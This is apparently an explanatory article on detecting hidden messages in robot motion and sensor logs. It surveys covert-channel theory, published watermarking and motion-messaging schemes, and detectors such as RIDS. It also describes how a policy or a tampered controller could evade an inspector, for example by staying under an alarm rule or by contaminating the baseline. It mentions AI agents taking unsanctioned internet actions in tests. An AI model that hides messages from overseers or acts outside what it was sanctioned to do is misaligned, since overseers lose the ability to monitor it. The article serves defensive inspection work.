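# Testing robot action and sensor streams for hidden messages

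## The inspection problem and the terms it needs

Steganalysis is the search for messages hidden in ordinary-looking data. Most of its methods were developed for digital images and network traffic, but a robot's action and sensor streams can also carry hidden messages. An action stream records the commands that the robot's control program issues, and a sensor stream records what its cameras, joint encoders and other instruments measure. A robot usually has many acceptable ways of doing a job, so the choice among them can encode a message and is reflected in both streams.

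One example is a mobile robot that carries trays between laboratory benches. It has a wheeled base, one arm and no network link. Its policy, the program that turns observations into actions, is a trained neural network. Fixed cameras film the room, and a logger on the robot records every joint angle a hundred times a second. Each evening a technician copies the day's footage and joint logs to a drive and releases them to people outside. One reason to isolate such a system is that AI agents with internet access sometimes take unsanctioned actions. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists 19 such actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs, by agents that the institute had deliberately given internet access.

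Isolating a robot from the network blocks messages sent over it, but messages can still leave in the logs on a storage drive. Suppose the arm could stop equally well at 41.2 or 41.4 degrees. If it stops at 41.2, and someone who later opens the log knows what that choice means, the log has passed them one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

The sender is whatever encodes the message. It could be the policy itself or a tampered-with component, such as a motor controller that slightly alters the policy's commands before they reach the joints. The cover is the ordinary behaviour around the message. The sender and receiver share a key, a secret needed to read the message. The inspector tests the recorded streams without having the key.

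### Covert channels and the prisoners' problem

The general problem is much older than learned policies. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data back to the program's owner. He listed some obvious leaks, such as a file that the owner can open later, and some less obvious ones. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary its ratio of computation to reading and writing, which a second program on the same machine could detect by monitoring the machine's performance.

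Lampson reserved the term "covert channels" for "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on system load. That channel is noisy, but he recognized that a suitable encoding can still get information through, however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. Transmission is slower as a result, but even a slow channel may still matter to an inspector. At one bit per minute, an eight-hour shift yields 480 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

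In Lampson's classification, the robot's joint log is more like the bill than the system load. He called the bill a legitimate channel, meaning one that exists to carry one kind of information but that a program can also use to carry another. The log likewise exists to report joint angles. Later usage is looser, and *Investigating the efficiency of detection methods against network covert timing channels* (Faber, 2021) counts the bill as a covert channel too. The looser sense suits the robot, because the inspector has the same work to do either way.

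Lampson's remedies were preventive. The customer could specify everything that goes into the channel, and the operating system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk accesses. If that was too burdensome, the customer could accept a limit on the channel's capacity. Both ideas should apply to the robot too. The developer could make the arm follow a fixed timetable, or round the released angles to the nearest degree. But a robot on a fixed timetable copes badly if somebody moves the bench, and a rounded log is less useful after an accident. Testing deals with whatever capacity the developer chooses to leave.

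Lampson's account has no opponent who reads the traffic. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) builds on the prisoners' problem, a scenario Simmons had published the year before. In Faber's summary, two prisoners want to plan an escape and can communicate only by messages that pass through intermediaries. The warden can read and alter every message, and will put both men in solitary confinement if he discovers the plan. Their messages therefore have to look innocent to a warden who already suspects them.

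In the laboratory, the prisoner who writes is the sender, the letter is the day's recording and the warden is the inspector. The other prisoner is the receiver, who can be anyone outside with the key. The prisoners could agree on their signals before their arrest, and a robot's sender and receiver need a similar opportunity, perhaps during training or when someone fits the tampered part.

The analogy is inexact in places. A warden can rewrite a letter, but the inspector here examines the recordings without changing them. The robot's motion has to get the trays to the right bench and obey the mechanics of the arm, so a sender has less freedom than a prisoner writing a letter. However, the amount of data helps the sender. At a hundred readings a second, an eight-hour day gives 2.88 million readings for each joint, and a sender may need to alter only a few of them.

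Simmons also showed how a sender can hide a message while following all of a system's rules. A digital signature is a number attached to a message to prove who sent it, and the signature schemes he examined require the signer to pick a fresh random number each time. He replaced that random number with the secret message. Anyone who checks the signature still finds it valid, but a receiver who knows the signer's secret value can recover the hidden message. Of the bits transmitted, a third carry the open message, a third authenticate it, and the remaining third, which the ordinary scheme wastes, carry the hidden one.

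Many robot policies offer a similar opening. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, write the action at step *k* as

*a*ₖ = μ(*o*ₖ) + Σ(*o*ₖ) ε*ₖ*

where *o*ₖ is the observation, μ is the mean action that the policy computes from it, ε*ₖ* is a random draw and Σ sets how large the random part may be. The whole second term is the policy noise. A sender that can substitute its own sequence for the random draws has a place to put a message, and Chang, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Motion as a Keyed Communication Channel*, have sent short messages through action noise on real robots.

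### Values and timing

A message can be hidden in how far the arm moves, a value such as the 41.2 degrees above, or in when it moves. For example, the robot could rest at each bench before picking up a tray, for 0.8 seconds to send a 0 and 1.0 second to send a 1. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, make the same distinction, describing a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

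The two-pause code is a robot version of what Faber describes as one of the earliest and simplest timing channels in computer networks. Sender and receiver agree on a list of delays, one for each symbol. The sender spaces its packets by these delays, and the receiver matches each gap to the nearest delay on the list, because the network changes the gaps slightly. In another scheme that Faber covers, the sender uses existing traffic, adding a fixed delay to a packet for a 1 and no delay for a 0. This scheme would suit a tampered motor controller, which could delay a command by a few hundredths of a second without any information about the task.

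Whether a timing signal can be detected depends on the recording's time resolution. A camera at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, while the example's joint log has an entry every 10 milliseconds. A single delay of 15 milliseconds would show in the log, but the camera could miss it. A receiver who has only the footage needs a coarser signal or many repetitions of a fine one, and either gives an inspector with access to the log more to find.

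Timing channels and value channels overlap more in robot motion than in a network packet. An arm that moves slightly slower than usual arrives late, and its angle at any instant along the way also differs from usual. One encoding can therefore leave traces in both the values and the timing. The inspector still needs separate tools, because timing tests come mostly from network security and value tests mostly from image forensics.

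### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

The inspector divides the recording into stretches called windows, and the test makes one decision about each. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the window contains only ordinary behaviour, and the alternative, H₁, is that it contains ordinary behaviour with a message in it. The test computes a single number from the window, called a score, and flags the window if the score exceeds a threshold.

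Such a test can flag a window that carries no message or miss one that does. The false-positive rate is the share of message-free windows that the test flags, and the detection rate is the share of message-carrying windows that it flags. Faber reports these two rates for network detectors but uses the term "true-positive rate" for the detection rate.

Here is an invented example. Let the score measure how unusual the robot's pauses are within a one-minute window. In message-free windows the scores follow a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A certain message shifts the centre to 14 and leaves the spread alone. The two bell curves overlap, so every threshold gives something away:

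| Threshold | Flagged per 1,000 message-free windows | Flagged per 1,000 message-carrying windows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 977 |
| 12 | 159 | 841 |
| 14 | 23 | 500 |
| 16 | 1 | 159 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's detection rate against its false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A test that flagged windows at random would lie on the diagonal, and a good test's curve bends far above it. People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a random message-carrying window scores higher than a random message-free one. In this example the area is 0.92, but an inspector who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand windows still misses 84 per cent of the windows that carry a message. The area mostly reflects performance at false-positive rates higher than this inspector can accept.

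A fainter message is harder to detect. If it shifts the centre only to 12, the threshold of 14 catches 159 windows in a thousand instead of 500, and the false positives stay at 23. Longer windows help. Suppose the inspector averages the scores of four one-minute windows, the original stronger message runs through all of them, and the four scores are independent. The spread then halves, and a threshold of 12 on the average gives 23 false positives and 977 detections per thousand. Scores from robot recordings are seldom independent, since the minute after a tray is dropped tends to resemble the minute before it is cleared up, so the gain from a longer window is usually smaller.

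If the inspector knew exactly how the data behaves under both hypotheses, the best test would be to divide the probability of the window under H₁ by its probability under H₀ and flag the window when the ratio is large enough. No other test has a higher detection rate at the same false-positive rate. In practice, the inspector knows H₀ better than H₁. Recordings taken to be free of messages, called the baseline, show how the data behaves under H₀, and the inspector can use them to set a threshold and estimate the false-positive rate. H₁ covers every encoding that any sender might devise, so a detection rate applies only to a particular encoding, usually one that the inspector or a researcher has simulated. A test that detects 98 per cent of messages sent in the two-pause code may detect none sent in a code that uses joint angles.

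A score high enough to raise an alarm is evidence that the window differs from the baseline, but the cause may be a worn gearbox or a freshly polished floor rather than a message. The chance that a flagged window holds a message depends on how rare messages are, as well as on both rates.

### Finding a message and reading it

An inspector can detect a hidden message without being able to read it. Detection needs only evidence that the recording is not what the robot would have produced without a message. Recovering the content requires the key or a way to break the scheme.

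Simmons gives a case where detection need not be the easier job. The sender has two secret encryption keys, and text encrypted with either one decrypts, under the same public key, to the same open message. A warden who decrypts the letter finds exactly the text he expected. The receiver finds the same text, then checks which secret key produced the letter, and that choice is the hidden bit. Simmons argued that, under reasonable conditions, detecting even the existence of such a channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. He named it "subliminal" because it operates in plain view without being detectable.

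His argument relies on encrypted text that looks random whichever key the sender uses. Robot motion has far more structure than that, so a sender has more patterns to disturb. Chang and colleagues say that their scheme hides the content of a message from observers without the key but does not hide that a signal is present. They left its resistance to steganalysis for future work, so it is not yet known how easily an inspector would find the signal in practice.

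If an inspector runs a known decoder with guessed keys and gets gibberish, that is no evidence that the recording is clean. When Chang and colleagues decoded message-carrying motion with the wrong keys, they recovered symbols at about the rate of chance, and they got much the same result when they used the right key on motion that carried no message.

The word "detection" also needs care. In the work of Amir and colleagues, the detector holds the key, regenerates the secret signal and measures how strongly it appears in the footage. The inspector has no such signal to compare against and can look only for departures from ordinary behaviour. This is harder, so success rates for key-holders do not transfer to the inspector. Their signal is also a watermark, meant to prove who owns a policy. An inspector who found it without the key would have good grounds to hold back the day's release, but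 could not tell from the signal alone whether it was an ownership mark or a leak.

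## Messages that have been hidden in robot motion

One well-tested way to hide a signal in a robot's motion is to put it in the policy noise. Amir and colleagues did this to watermark policies for ownership, using a method they call Colored Noise Coherency, which later work extended to short messages. Other researchers have hidden signals in the random numbers from which a policy builds its actions, in the objects around the robot, or in the last digits of its joint angles. Each method leaves different traces.

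### Replacing the policy noise

In an ordinary noisy policy, the random draws are independent, so a nudge to the left at one step doesn't help predict the next nudge. Colored Noise Coherency replaces these draws, written ε*ₖ* in the formula for the action, with a keyed sequence. The key consists of a seed for a random-number generator and a secret band of frequencies. The generator produces independent draws, then a filter removes frequencies outside the band and the result is rescaled to the usual variance.

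Amir and colleagues prove that the action at any single step keeps exactly its old probability distribution, but neighbouring draws are now correlated. A shape test, which looks at how values are distributed and ignores their order, would therefore detect nothing in the draws. A regularity test, which looks at how values depend on earlier values, might detect something. Amir and colleagues concede that someone who averaged the robot's motion over a long period might locate the frequency band. They advise owners to pick a band that interferes little with the robot's own behaviour, so an inspector may find extra energy at frequencies where the robot's motion normally has little. In a simulated pendulum task, their first band disturbed the policy, and they had to move it to lower frequencies.

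The signal can survive the journey from motor command to footage. The key-holder's detector measures coherency, which works like a correlation coefficient between the keyed sequence and the observed motion, calculated separately at each frequency. Fixed linear effects, such as an arm that responds weakly to fast commands, do not reduce it. A signal added to motor torques can therefore still show up in velocities estimated from video. Coherency falls when other things move the robot at the same frequencies. For steady, linear dynamics,

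|*C*(*f*)|² = SINR(*f*) / (SINR(*f*) + 1)

where *C*(*f*) is the coherency at frequency *f*, and SINR(*f*) is the power of the hidden signal divided by the combined power of the robot's own behaviour and the measurement noise. If the two powers are equal, the squared coherency is 0.5. If the signal has a tenth of the power of everything else, it is about 0.09, and the key-holder needs a longer recording to tell it from chance. In most of the environments that Amir and colleagues tried, detection levelled off near its maximum after roughly 1,000 policy steps.

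The real-robot test used the RoboMaster, a small wheeled machine, which drove to random goals while a motion-capture system tracked it. The test had 40 replications of 50 seconds, each with a marked and an unmarked run. The simulations had 100 replications on tasks that included navigation, balancing a pendulum and running on two legs. Detection was near-perfect in simulation, even from rendered video, and on the real robot the method was among the best of those compared. The marked robot's paths looked much like the unmarked ones. The key-holder could still detect the mark with 200 frames missing, or with the viewing plane tilted by as much as 60 degrees, so a badly placed camera may not stop a message from getting through.

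One rival scheme in the comparison added a sum of sine waves at secret frequencies. The key-holder could detect it as easily as coloured noise, but a detector with the wrong key also found it, possibly because sine waves concentrate their energy in a few sharp peaks that a detector can pick up without having the exact frequencies. A detector with the wrong key did not find coloured noise, although a test for any unusual band of frequencies might.

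In a second set of experiments, reported in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a keyed sine signal between 1 and 2 hertz to the actions of two robot policies. The signal's peaks were plainly visible in a plot of the actions' frequencies. They treat this as a weakness of all marks confined to a narrow band, including Colored Noise Coherency. But their experiment used sine waves, which had already proved less private than coloured noise, so it does not show how visible coloured noise would be.

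### Sending messages through the noise

Colored Noise Coherency detects only whether a particular keyed signal is present. Chang and colleagues built a messaging system on it, Messaging through Motion, by giving each symbol in an alphabet its own seed. To send a symbol, the robot runs with that symbol's noise for a fixed time. The receiver regenerates the noise for every possible symbol, compares each version with the observed motion and picks the best match. With an alphabet of eight symbols, each symbol carries three bits.

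They tried this on four RoboMaster robots. Each robot followed a zigzag route and then drove to one of four targets, and the noise in its velocity commands encoded its target as a two-bit message. After 10 seconds, a receiver with the key and the motion-capture data had decoded all four messages correctly in each of 20 runs, so the robots together sent 8 bits in 10 seconds. After 6 seconds, the receiver had all four messages right in 19 runs, and after 4 seconds, in 13.

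In the simulated tasks, the receiver had only video. The table gives the percentage of correct decodings alongside the figures for the wrong-key and no-message controls.

| Task | Message and time | Right key | Wrong key | No message sent | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (navigation) | 3 bits in 10.8 s | 100 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Lunar Lander (rocket landing) | 3 bits in 5.8 s | 100 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
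| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 3 bits in 4.8 s | 100 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Football (three robots per side) | 6 bits in 51.6 s | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| RoboMaster (real robots) | 8 bits in 10 s | 100 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

The only control result that differs from chance is Lunar Lander with the wrong key, where the 95 per cent confidence interval (12.6 to 16.9) just excludes the chance rate. One small difference in ten comparisons is not surprising.

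For a single real robot, the rate is 0.2 bits a second. Over 24 hours that would be 17,280 bits, or about 2.2 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. The tray-carrying robot could send 720 bytes in an eight-hour shift, or a 256-bit encryption key in just over 21 minutes.

These totals are extrapolations from very short messages. The longest in the experiments was 10 bits, in Lunar Lander, and it arrived intact in 90 per cent of runs. The real robots made no errors in 80 symbols at the 10-second setting, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to 4.5 per cent. At that rate, nearly 400 of a day's 8,640 symbols would be wrong, and correcting them would take up part of the capacity. Sender and receiver also agreed on the message length, alphabet and symbol boundaries in advance, and the experiments assumed that the receiver knew when the message began. Without these arrangements,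 a receiver would find it harder to decode a message from a whole day's footage.

### What the noise could give away

In the Reacher task, for example, the policy acts 50 times a second, so ordinary independent noise spreads its power evenly from 0 to 25 hertz. The message noise has the same total power but occupies only the band from 0.5 to 5 hertz. With a perfect filter, it would have about 5.6 times the usual power inside that band and none outside it. The footage would show a blurred version of this pattern, mixed with the arm's deliberate movement.

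Repeated noise patterns could leave another trace. Chang and colleagues drew new seeds for every run so that their results would not depend on one lucky set, but they expect a deployed system to keep the same seeds for a long time. Each symbol would then produce the same noise pattern every time it was used. A robot that transmitted all day using four 10-second symbols would repeat each pattern about 2,160 times, and the researchers acknowledge that an observer without the key could compare recordings and notice the correlation.

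The guarantee about the distribution of actions applies only to policies that are already noisy. Of the five tasks, only Reacher had such a policy. The other four, including those on real robots, used deterministic controllers, and the researchers added noise to carry the message. An inspector with recordings of the same controller running normally would find hidden messages easier to detect in those four tasks, because any noise would be a change.

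Task performance is a poor guide to whether a robot's motion carries a message. Chang and colleagues compared message-carrying runs with runs that had the same amount of meaningless noise and, where the controller was deterministic, with noise-free runs. In Discovery, the robot finished an average of 0.240 metres from its goal with or without a message. The Lunar Lander score fell from 266 without noise to 254 with a message, but it varied by about 100 points between runs, and meaningless noise also lowered it to 255. The drop was clearer in Football, where the scoring rate fell from 1.00 to 0.90, but with meaningless noise it was 0.88. The loss therefore came from the added noise rather than the message in it. The researchers did not measure energy use or motor wear, which might be more sensitive to the change.

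### Hiding the key in the policy's starting noise

Many newer robot policies do not add noise to a finished action. They start from a vector of random numbers and transform it, over several steps, into a short batch of movements. Liu and colleagues put their own ownership mark into that starting vector, using

*z*′ = √(1 − β²) *z* + β*r*

where *z* is the ordinary random vector, *r* is a vector generated from the key, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mark. If *z* and *r* are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution, *z*′ follows it too. No test on individual starting vectors could then tell marked from unmarked ones. The policy's own computation scatters the signal across the movement, so the actions should not show the narrow peak that a sine wave leaves.

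Liu and colleagues used the key and 16 recorded episodes to detect every marked policy at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, in all four combinations of two policies and two simulated task suites. Task success changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points. The method can also identify which of several keys a policy is using, so a sender could convey a little information by choosing a key, although the paper is about ownership rather than messages.

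The version they tested may be easier to detect than the mathematics suggests. They set β to 1, so that the key alone determined the marked vectors, and built *r* from four tones between 1 and 2 hertz, which have a pattern over time that independent random numbers lack. However, at most five batches per episode carried the mark, which limits what an inspector could gain by averaging.

This scheme is also harder for the receiver. To recover the starting vector, the receiver has to run a copy of the policy on the robot's observations and search for the vector that best reproduces the robot's actions. Someone who had the tray robot's joint logs but not the images from its own camera would probably struggle to do this.

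### Messages that start outside the robot

A message can also enter the motion without any change to the robot's software. In *Cyber-Physical Steganography in Robotic Motion Control* (Chang, Lin and Echizen, 2025), a person in the room chooses an object to place near a robot arm. The policy reacts to the object in the camera's view, and the arm takes a slightly different path. The receiver reads the message from the arm's recorded actions. The lead author is not the Chang who led the work on Messaging through Motion.

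The sender prepares a codebook by trial and error in a simulator. In each trial, the sender puts a random object in the scene and records the resulting movement, and a function set by the key assigns that movement to one of *n* symbols. The sender continues until every symbol has at least one object that produces it. The expected number of trials is *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), which is about 22 for eight symbols. The researchers generated 25 altered movements for each of four tasks, such as closing a drawer or picking up a can. By their formula, 25 trials cover all eight symbols about 74 per cent of the time.

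The method hid one to three bits in each movement and was tested only in simulation. Its decoding function relies on hashing, which turns even slightly different inputs into unrelated outputs, so small measurement errors on a real arm could garble the message. The researchers set that problem aside. They checked secrecy only by comparing how long the movements took, and found no consistent lengthening or shortening. They did no steganalysis and knew of no steganalysis methods designed for robot motion.

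An inspector who looks only for tampering with the policy would miss this kind of message. If the inspector runs a trusted copy of the tray robot's policy on the recorded observations and subtracts the predicted actions from the real ones, the difference, called the residual, should look normal. This is because the robot did exactly what its policy would do in that scene. The evidence is in the scene, perhaps a cup that keeps appearing in different places on the bench.

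### An early test with human viewers

In *"Robot Steganography"?*, Cooney, Järpe and Vinel (2021) imagined robots that could discreetly warn of danger, such as a cleaning robot in a care home that detects signs that a resident is being mistreated. They programmed Baxter, a two-armed robot, to send distress messages in several ways at once. It opened and closed a gripper in Morse code behind its other arm, and it stored text in the least significant bits (the digits that affect a number least) of its recorded arm angles. In a separate video, it put Morse code into the pauses in its speech, with 100 milliseconds for a dot and 200 for a dash.

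Twenty people each watched two pairs of videos and guessed which video in each pair contained a message. They were right 21 times out of 40, about what chance would give, but 40 guesses are too few to rule out a true success rate of 65 per cent. The viewers saw the robot from an angle chosen to hide the gripper and had no access to the recorded numbers. The study shows that casual viewers may not notice a message, but it provides little evidence about whether an inspector who can analyse the log would miss it. A message in the smallest digits of a joint angle might be invisible on camera and still give those digits an odd distribution.

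### Which tests apply

Their designers describe these schemes as watermarking, steganography or benign signalling. Chang and colleagues, for instance, suggest that an autonomous vehicle could use motion to signal to regulators which operating rules it is following. Some motion signalling is not hidden. In *Swarm sign language* (Rey, Moras and colleagues, 2026), drones fly recognisable patterns that other drones read by camera when radio might be jammed. People designed the encoding in all of this work, and none of it shows a policy that learned on its own to hide messages.

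The last column of the table below is inferred from how each scheme works, not from trials of the tests on robots.

| Scheme | What it alters | What it leaves unchanged | Tests that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Noise Coherency (Amir and colleagues) | The order of the policy noise, with its power concentrated in a secret band | The distribution of the action at each step | Regularity tests and frequency analysis of the residual |
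| Messaging through Motion (Chang and colleagues) | The order of the noise, with a separate pattern for each symbol; adds noise to deterministic controllers | The distribution of each action, if the policy was already noisy | Regularity tests, frequency analysis and searches for repeated patterns; a shape test if the controller is normally noise-free |
| Keyed starting noise (Liu and colleagues) | The random vectors behind a few batches of movements | The distribution of individual vectors, if the keyed part is itself ordinary random noise | Possibly a learned detector trained on marked and unmarked runs |
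| Objects in the scene (Chang, Lin and Echizen) | The surroundings and, through them, the robot's path | The policy and its noise | Comparison of scenes and paths across repeats of the same job; the residual should look normal |
| Distress messages from Baxter (Cooney and colleagues) | Gripper timing, pauses in speech and the smallest digits of arm angles | The overall appearance of the behaviour, to a casual viewer | Timing tests for the gripper and pauses; a shape test on the smallest digits |

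## Recording the streams and building a baseline

A test for hidden messages compares a recording with the robot's ordinary behaviour, so the inspector has to collect both. The inspector first chooses where to record. The signal passes through software, motors and gears between the policy and an outside camera. Each of these can weaken a message, and can add one if it has been tampered with.

### Where to record

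| Recording point | What physics and sampling have already blurred | What could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy mean and noise, logged separately | Almost nothing, apart from rounding | The policy's own software, by reporting part of a message as "mean" |
| Commanded actions | Rounding and limits on command size; mean and noise are now mixed together | Any software between the policy and the logger |
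| Joint encoders | Inertia, friction and slack in the gears; the encoder's smallest step | The motor controller, if the readings pass through it |
| Inertial sensors | Slow movements, which barely register; vibration and drift | Any component that relays the readings |
| Event timestamps, such as when a gripper closes | Software delays and the resolution of the clock | The program that writes the timestamp |
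| Outside cameras | Frame rate, viewing angle, objects in the way and a separate clock | Nothing on the robot, although it can move out of view |

The inspector has to test every stream that leaves the building. For the tray-carrying robot, these are the footage and the joint log. The inspector can use the other streams to trace the source of an oddity in those two.

Motors weaken fast changes in their commands more than slow ones. If a joint follows its commands with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, a command that oscillates at 0.5 hertz reaches the joint at about 95 per cent of its size, but one at 5 hertz reaches it at only about 30 per cent. Inertial sensors respond more strongly to fast movements because, for a movement of a given size, acceleration grows with the square of the frequency. A tremor of 0.1 millimetres produces an acceleration of about 1.6 metres per second squared at 20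 hertz, but only about 0.001 at 0.5 hertz.

A recording represents frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. That limit is 50 hertz for the joint log and 15 hertz for a camera at 30 frames a second. Movements above the limit can show up at a false, lower frequency. For example, a 20-hertz vibration would look like a 10-hertz one on camera, so an inspector who finds something odd at 10 hertz in the footage should check the joint log too.

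The streams need a common clock. If a joint is turning at 60 degrees a second and the clocks of two logs are 10 milliseconds apart, their angle readings will differ by 0.6 degrees, three times the difference between stopping at 41.2 and 41.4 degrees. Amir and colleagues found that the basic detector used by the key-holder quickly failed as the delay between the start of the policy and the start of the recording grew. Detection became near-perfect again when they estimated the delay and corrected for it. An inspector has no keyed signal to align with the recording, but can align two logs of the same movement.

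Amir and colleagues also warn that someone may tamper with a robot's own logs, and the altered log can carry a hidden message. In *Information Hiding in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lamshöft (2025) studied an industrial controller that rewrites the last digits of its sensor readings before sending them to a database. Anyone with the key and access to the database can read the message later. Using data from an experimental water-treatment plant, he changed readings only when their normal noise was large enough to hide the change. Two classifiers built by his colleague Tom Neubert detected over 80 per cent of the altered data when nearly every reading carried part of the message, but about 41 and 42 per cent when only one reading in three did.

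A tampered motor controller could do the same to joint angles. An outside camera would be too coarse to reveal the changes. A second logger wired directly to the encoder might reveal them, because the last digits of its readings would differ from those in the released log.

### Subtracting the ordinary behaviour

Carrying a tray may swing a joint through 90 degrees, while a hidden message may change its angle by a fifth of a degree. The inspector therefore predicts the ordinary behaviour, subtracts that prediction from the recorded stream, and tests the residual.

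With a trusted copy of a noisy policy and a record of its observations, the inspector can subtract the mean action, which leaves

*a*ₖ − μ(*o*ₖ) = Σ(*o*ₖ) ε*ₖ*

Dividing by Σ then recovers the random draw ε*ₖ*. This is necessary because a policy's actions may be less noisy in some situations than in others. Suppose Σ is 0.2 near a bench and 1.0 in the open. A residual of 0.6 is three standard deviations from the mean near the bench, which is unusual, but well within the normal range in the open. Combining residuals from both places without dividing would give an odd-looking distribution even if there were no message.

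The draws recovered from a clean policy should be independent of one another, unlike coloured noise. Many policies limit their actions to what the motors can do. The inspector can reverse a smooth limiting function. But if the software cuts off a command at the maximum, the size of the original draw is lost and the inspector has to leave that step out.

This method misses messages in the mean action, such as a trained habit of stopping at 41.2 degrees to send a 0 and 41.4 to send a 1. The copy predicts the same stop, so the subtraction removes the message along with the movement.

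Another option is to use a model of the robot's dynamics to predict the motion from the commands, then subtract the prediction from the measured motion. The residual shows what happened after the commands were issued, such as a motor controller adding small movements.

An inspector with neither a policy nor a dynamics model can use a method from image forensics. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) isolates the noise in a photograph with a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours. In a joint log, the simplest equivalent is to subtract the average of the previous and next readings from each reading. This removes steady movement but also most slow messages. At a hundred readings a second, only about 5 per cent of a 5-hertz oscillation remains, and 5 hertz was the highest frequency in the band Chang and colleagues used for their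 simulated arm.

### A detector built on a dynamics model

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes RIDS, a robot intrusion detection system based on a dynamics model. RIDS is designed to catch attacks that could send a robot off course, such as fake position signals or altered wheel commands. The team tested it on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot that can work out its position from its wheel encoders, a laser range finder or a motion-capture system.

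RIDS models the robot with two equations:

*x*ₖ = *f*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ₋₁) + process noise

*z*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ) + measurement noise

Here *x* is the robot's position and heading, *u* is the command and *z* is the set of sensor readings. The function *f* predicts how a command moves the robot, and *h* predicts what the sensors should then read. At each control step, RIDS works as follows:

1. It collects the planned command and the readings from all three sensors.
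2. It sets up several hypotheses about which sensors are sound. Under each one, it predicts the robot's new position and compares this with the sensors it is treating as sound. The gap gives an estimate of how far the executed command differed from the planned one.
3. It repeats the prediction with the corrected command, adjusts the result using the trusted sensors, and compares it with the remaining sensors. Any gap is an estimate of tampering with those sensors.
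4. It chooses the hypothesis that best fits the data.
5. It compares the estimated tampering with the expected noise, using a chi-square test, which combines several deviations into one score.
6. It raises an alarm after two positive results in a row for the sensors, or three out of six for the wheels. This prevents a single bump in the floor from setting it off.

Guo and colleagues ran the robot along the same path 20 times, 11 times with a different attack and 9 times with none. RIDS detected every attack, on average 0.35 seconds after a sensor attack began and 0.61 seconds after a wheel attack began. False-positive and false-negative rates averaged 0.86 per cent and 0.97 per cent. These are shares of individual moments rather than of whole runs, and most of the errors came just as an attack started or stopped. The researchers chose the alarm settings using the same 20 runs, so the error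 rates could be higher on new ones.

The attacks were much larger than the changes needed to carry a hidden message. The altered wheel commands changed each wheel's speed by nearly the robot's full travelling speed of about 5 centimetres a second, and the false position signals were off by 7 to 10 centimetres. RIDS raised no alarm if the position shift was under 2 centimetres or the speed change was under 6 millimetres a second, about an eighth of the travelling speed. Guo and colleagues argue that such small changes do little harm, because the robot keeps correcting its course and the errors do not build up. But changes too small to push the robot off course can still carry a message, because a receiver with the key can combine many that would each look like noise.

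A sender could also exploit the alarm rule. A tampered wheel controller that disturbed only one step in six would usually stay below the three-out-of-six requirement, even if the disturbance was large. An inspector working overnight does not need an alarm within a second, so they could drop this rule and examine residuals over a much longer window. Averaging the residuals would not be enough, because equal nudges to the left and right cancel out.

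More fundamentally, RIDS treats the planner, the software that issues the commands, as trusted. If the tray robot's policy is the sender, the message is already in the commands. The motors carry them out correctly, so the residual looks normal. A system like RIDS could therefore help detect a tampered motor controller or sensor, but not a message sent by the policy.

### Finding recordings without messages

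If a policy has been hiding messages since its first day, the baseline recorded from it will contain messages too. In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 14 flagged 23 in a thousand clean windows and 500 in a thousand that carried a message. If every baseline window carried the message, an inspector aiming for the same 23 false alarms per thousand would set the threshold at 18. The test would then flag only 23 in a thousand message-carrying windows.

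If the message contaminated even 5 per cent of the baseline windows, the threshold would rise to about 14.9 and the detection rate would fall from 50 to about 32 per cent. Published robot experiments do not appear to have dealt with this problem, so the case for each of the following remedies rests on argument rather than experiment.

As one remedy, the inspector could supply the policy's random draws from a trusted generator and record the robot at its usual work. All the marks that Amir and colleagues compared are added when the policy runs and leave its training unchanged, so fresh draws would give clean recordings of the same policy on the same robot. The inspector would need to compare the draws with the residuals to check that the robot used them. However, this remedy would not remove messages in the mean action or from a tampered motor controller.

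Simulator runs exclude tampered hardware, and the inspector can produce thousands of hours of them. But the simulator still runs the suspect policy, so these runs also need trusted random draws, and any message in the policy's mean action will remain. Simulated gears and floors also differ from real ones. In experiments by Amir and colleagues, some of the rival marks were harder to detect on the real robot than in simulation with the same policy. This suggests that results from a simulated baseline may not carry over to the real robot.

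Of these remedies, only an independently trained policy addresses messages in the mean action. Different people would train it from different starting weights, without using recordings of the suspect policy, since a policy trained to imitate those recordings might also learn the habits that carry messages. But two message-free policies can also move differently, for example if one always approaches a bench from the left and the other from the right. The inspector would need several independent policies to learn how much message-free ones vary, and a small message could easily fit within that variation.

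The inspector's own draws are the best choice for detecting messages in the noise because they change the least about the robot. An independent policy may provide some evidence of messages in the mean, but probably not enough on its own to raise an alarm.

### Matching the conditions

A clean baseline can still mislead if the inspector records it under different conditions from the streams being tested. This is source mismatch, a difference between the data used to fit a detector and the data it is later used on. Image researchers call it cover-source mismatch (CSM). *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) lists differences in sensors, camera settings, processing and image size among its causes.

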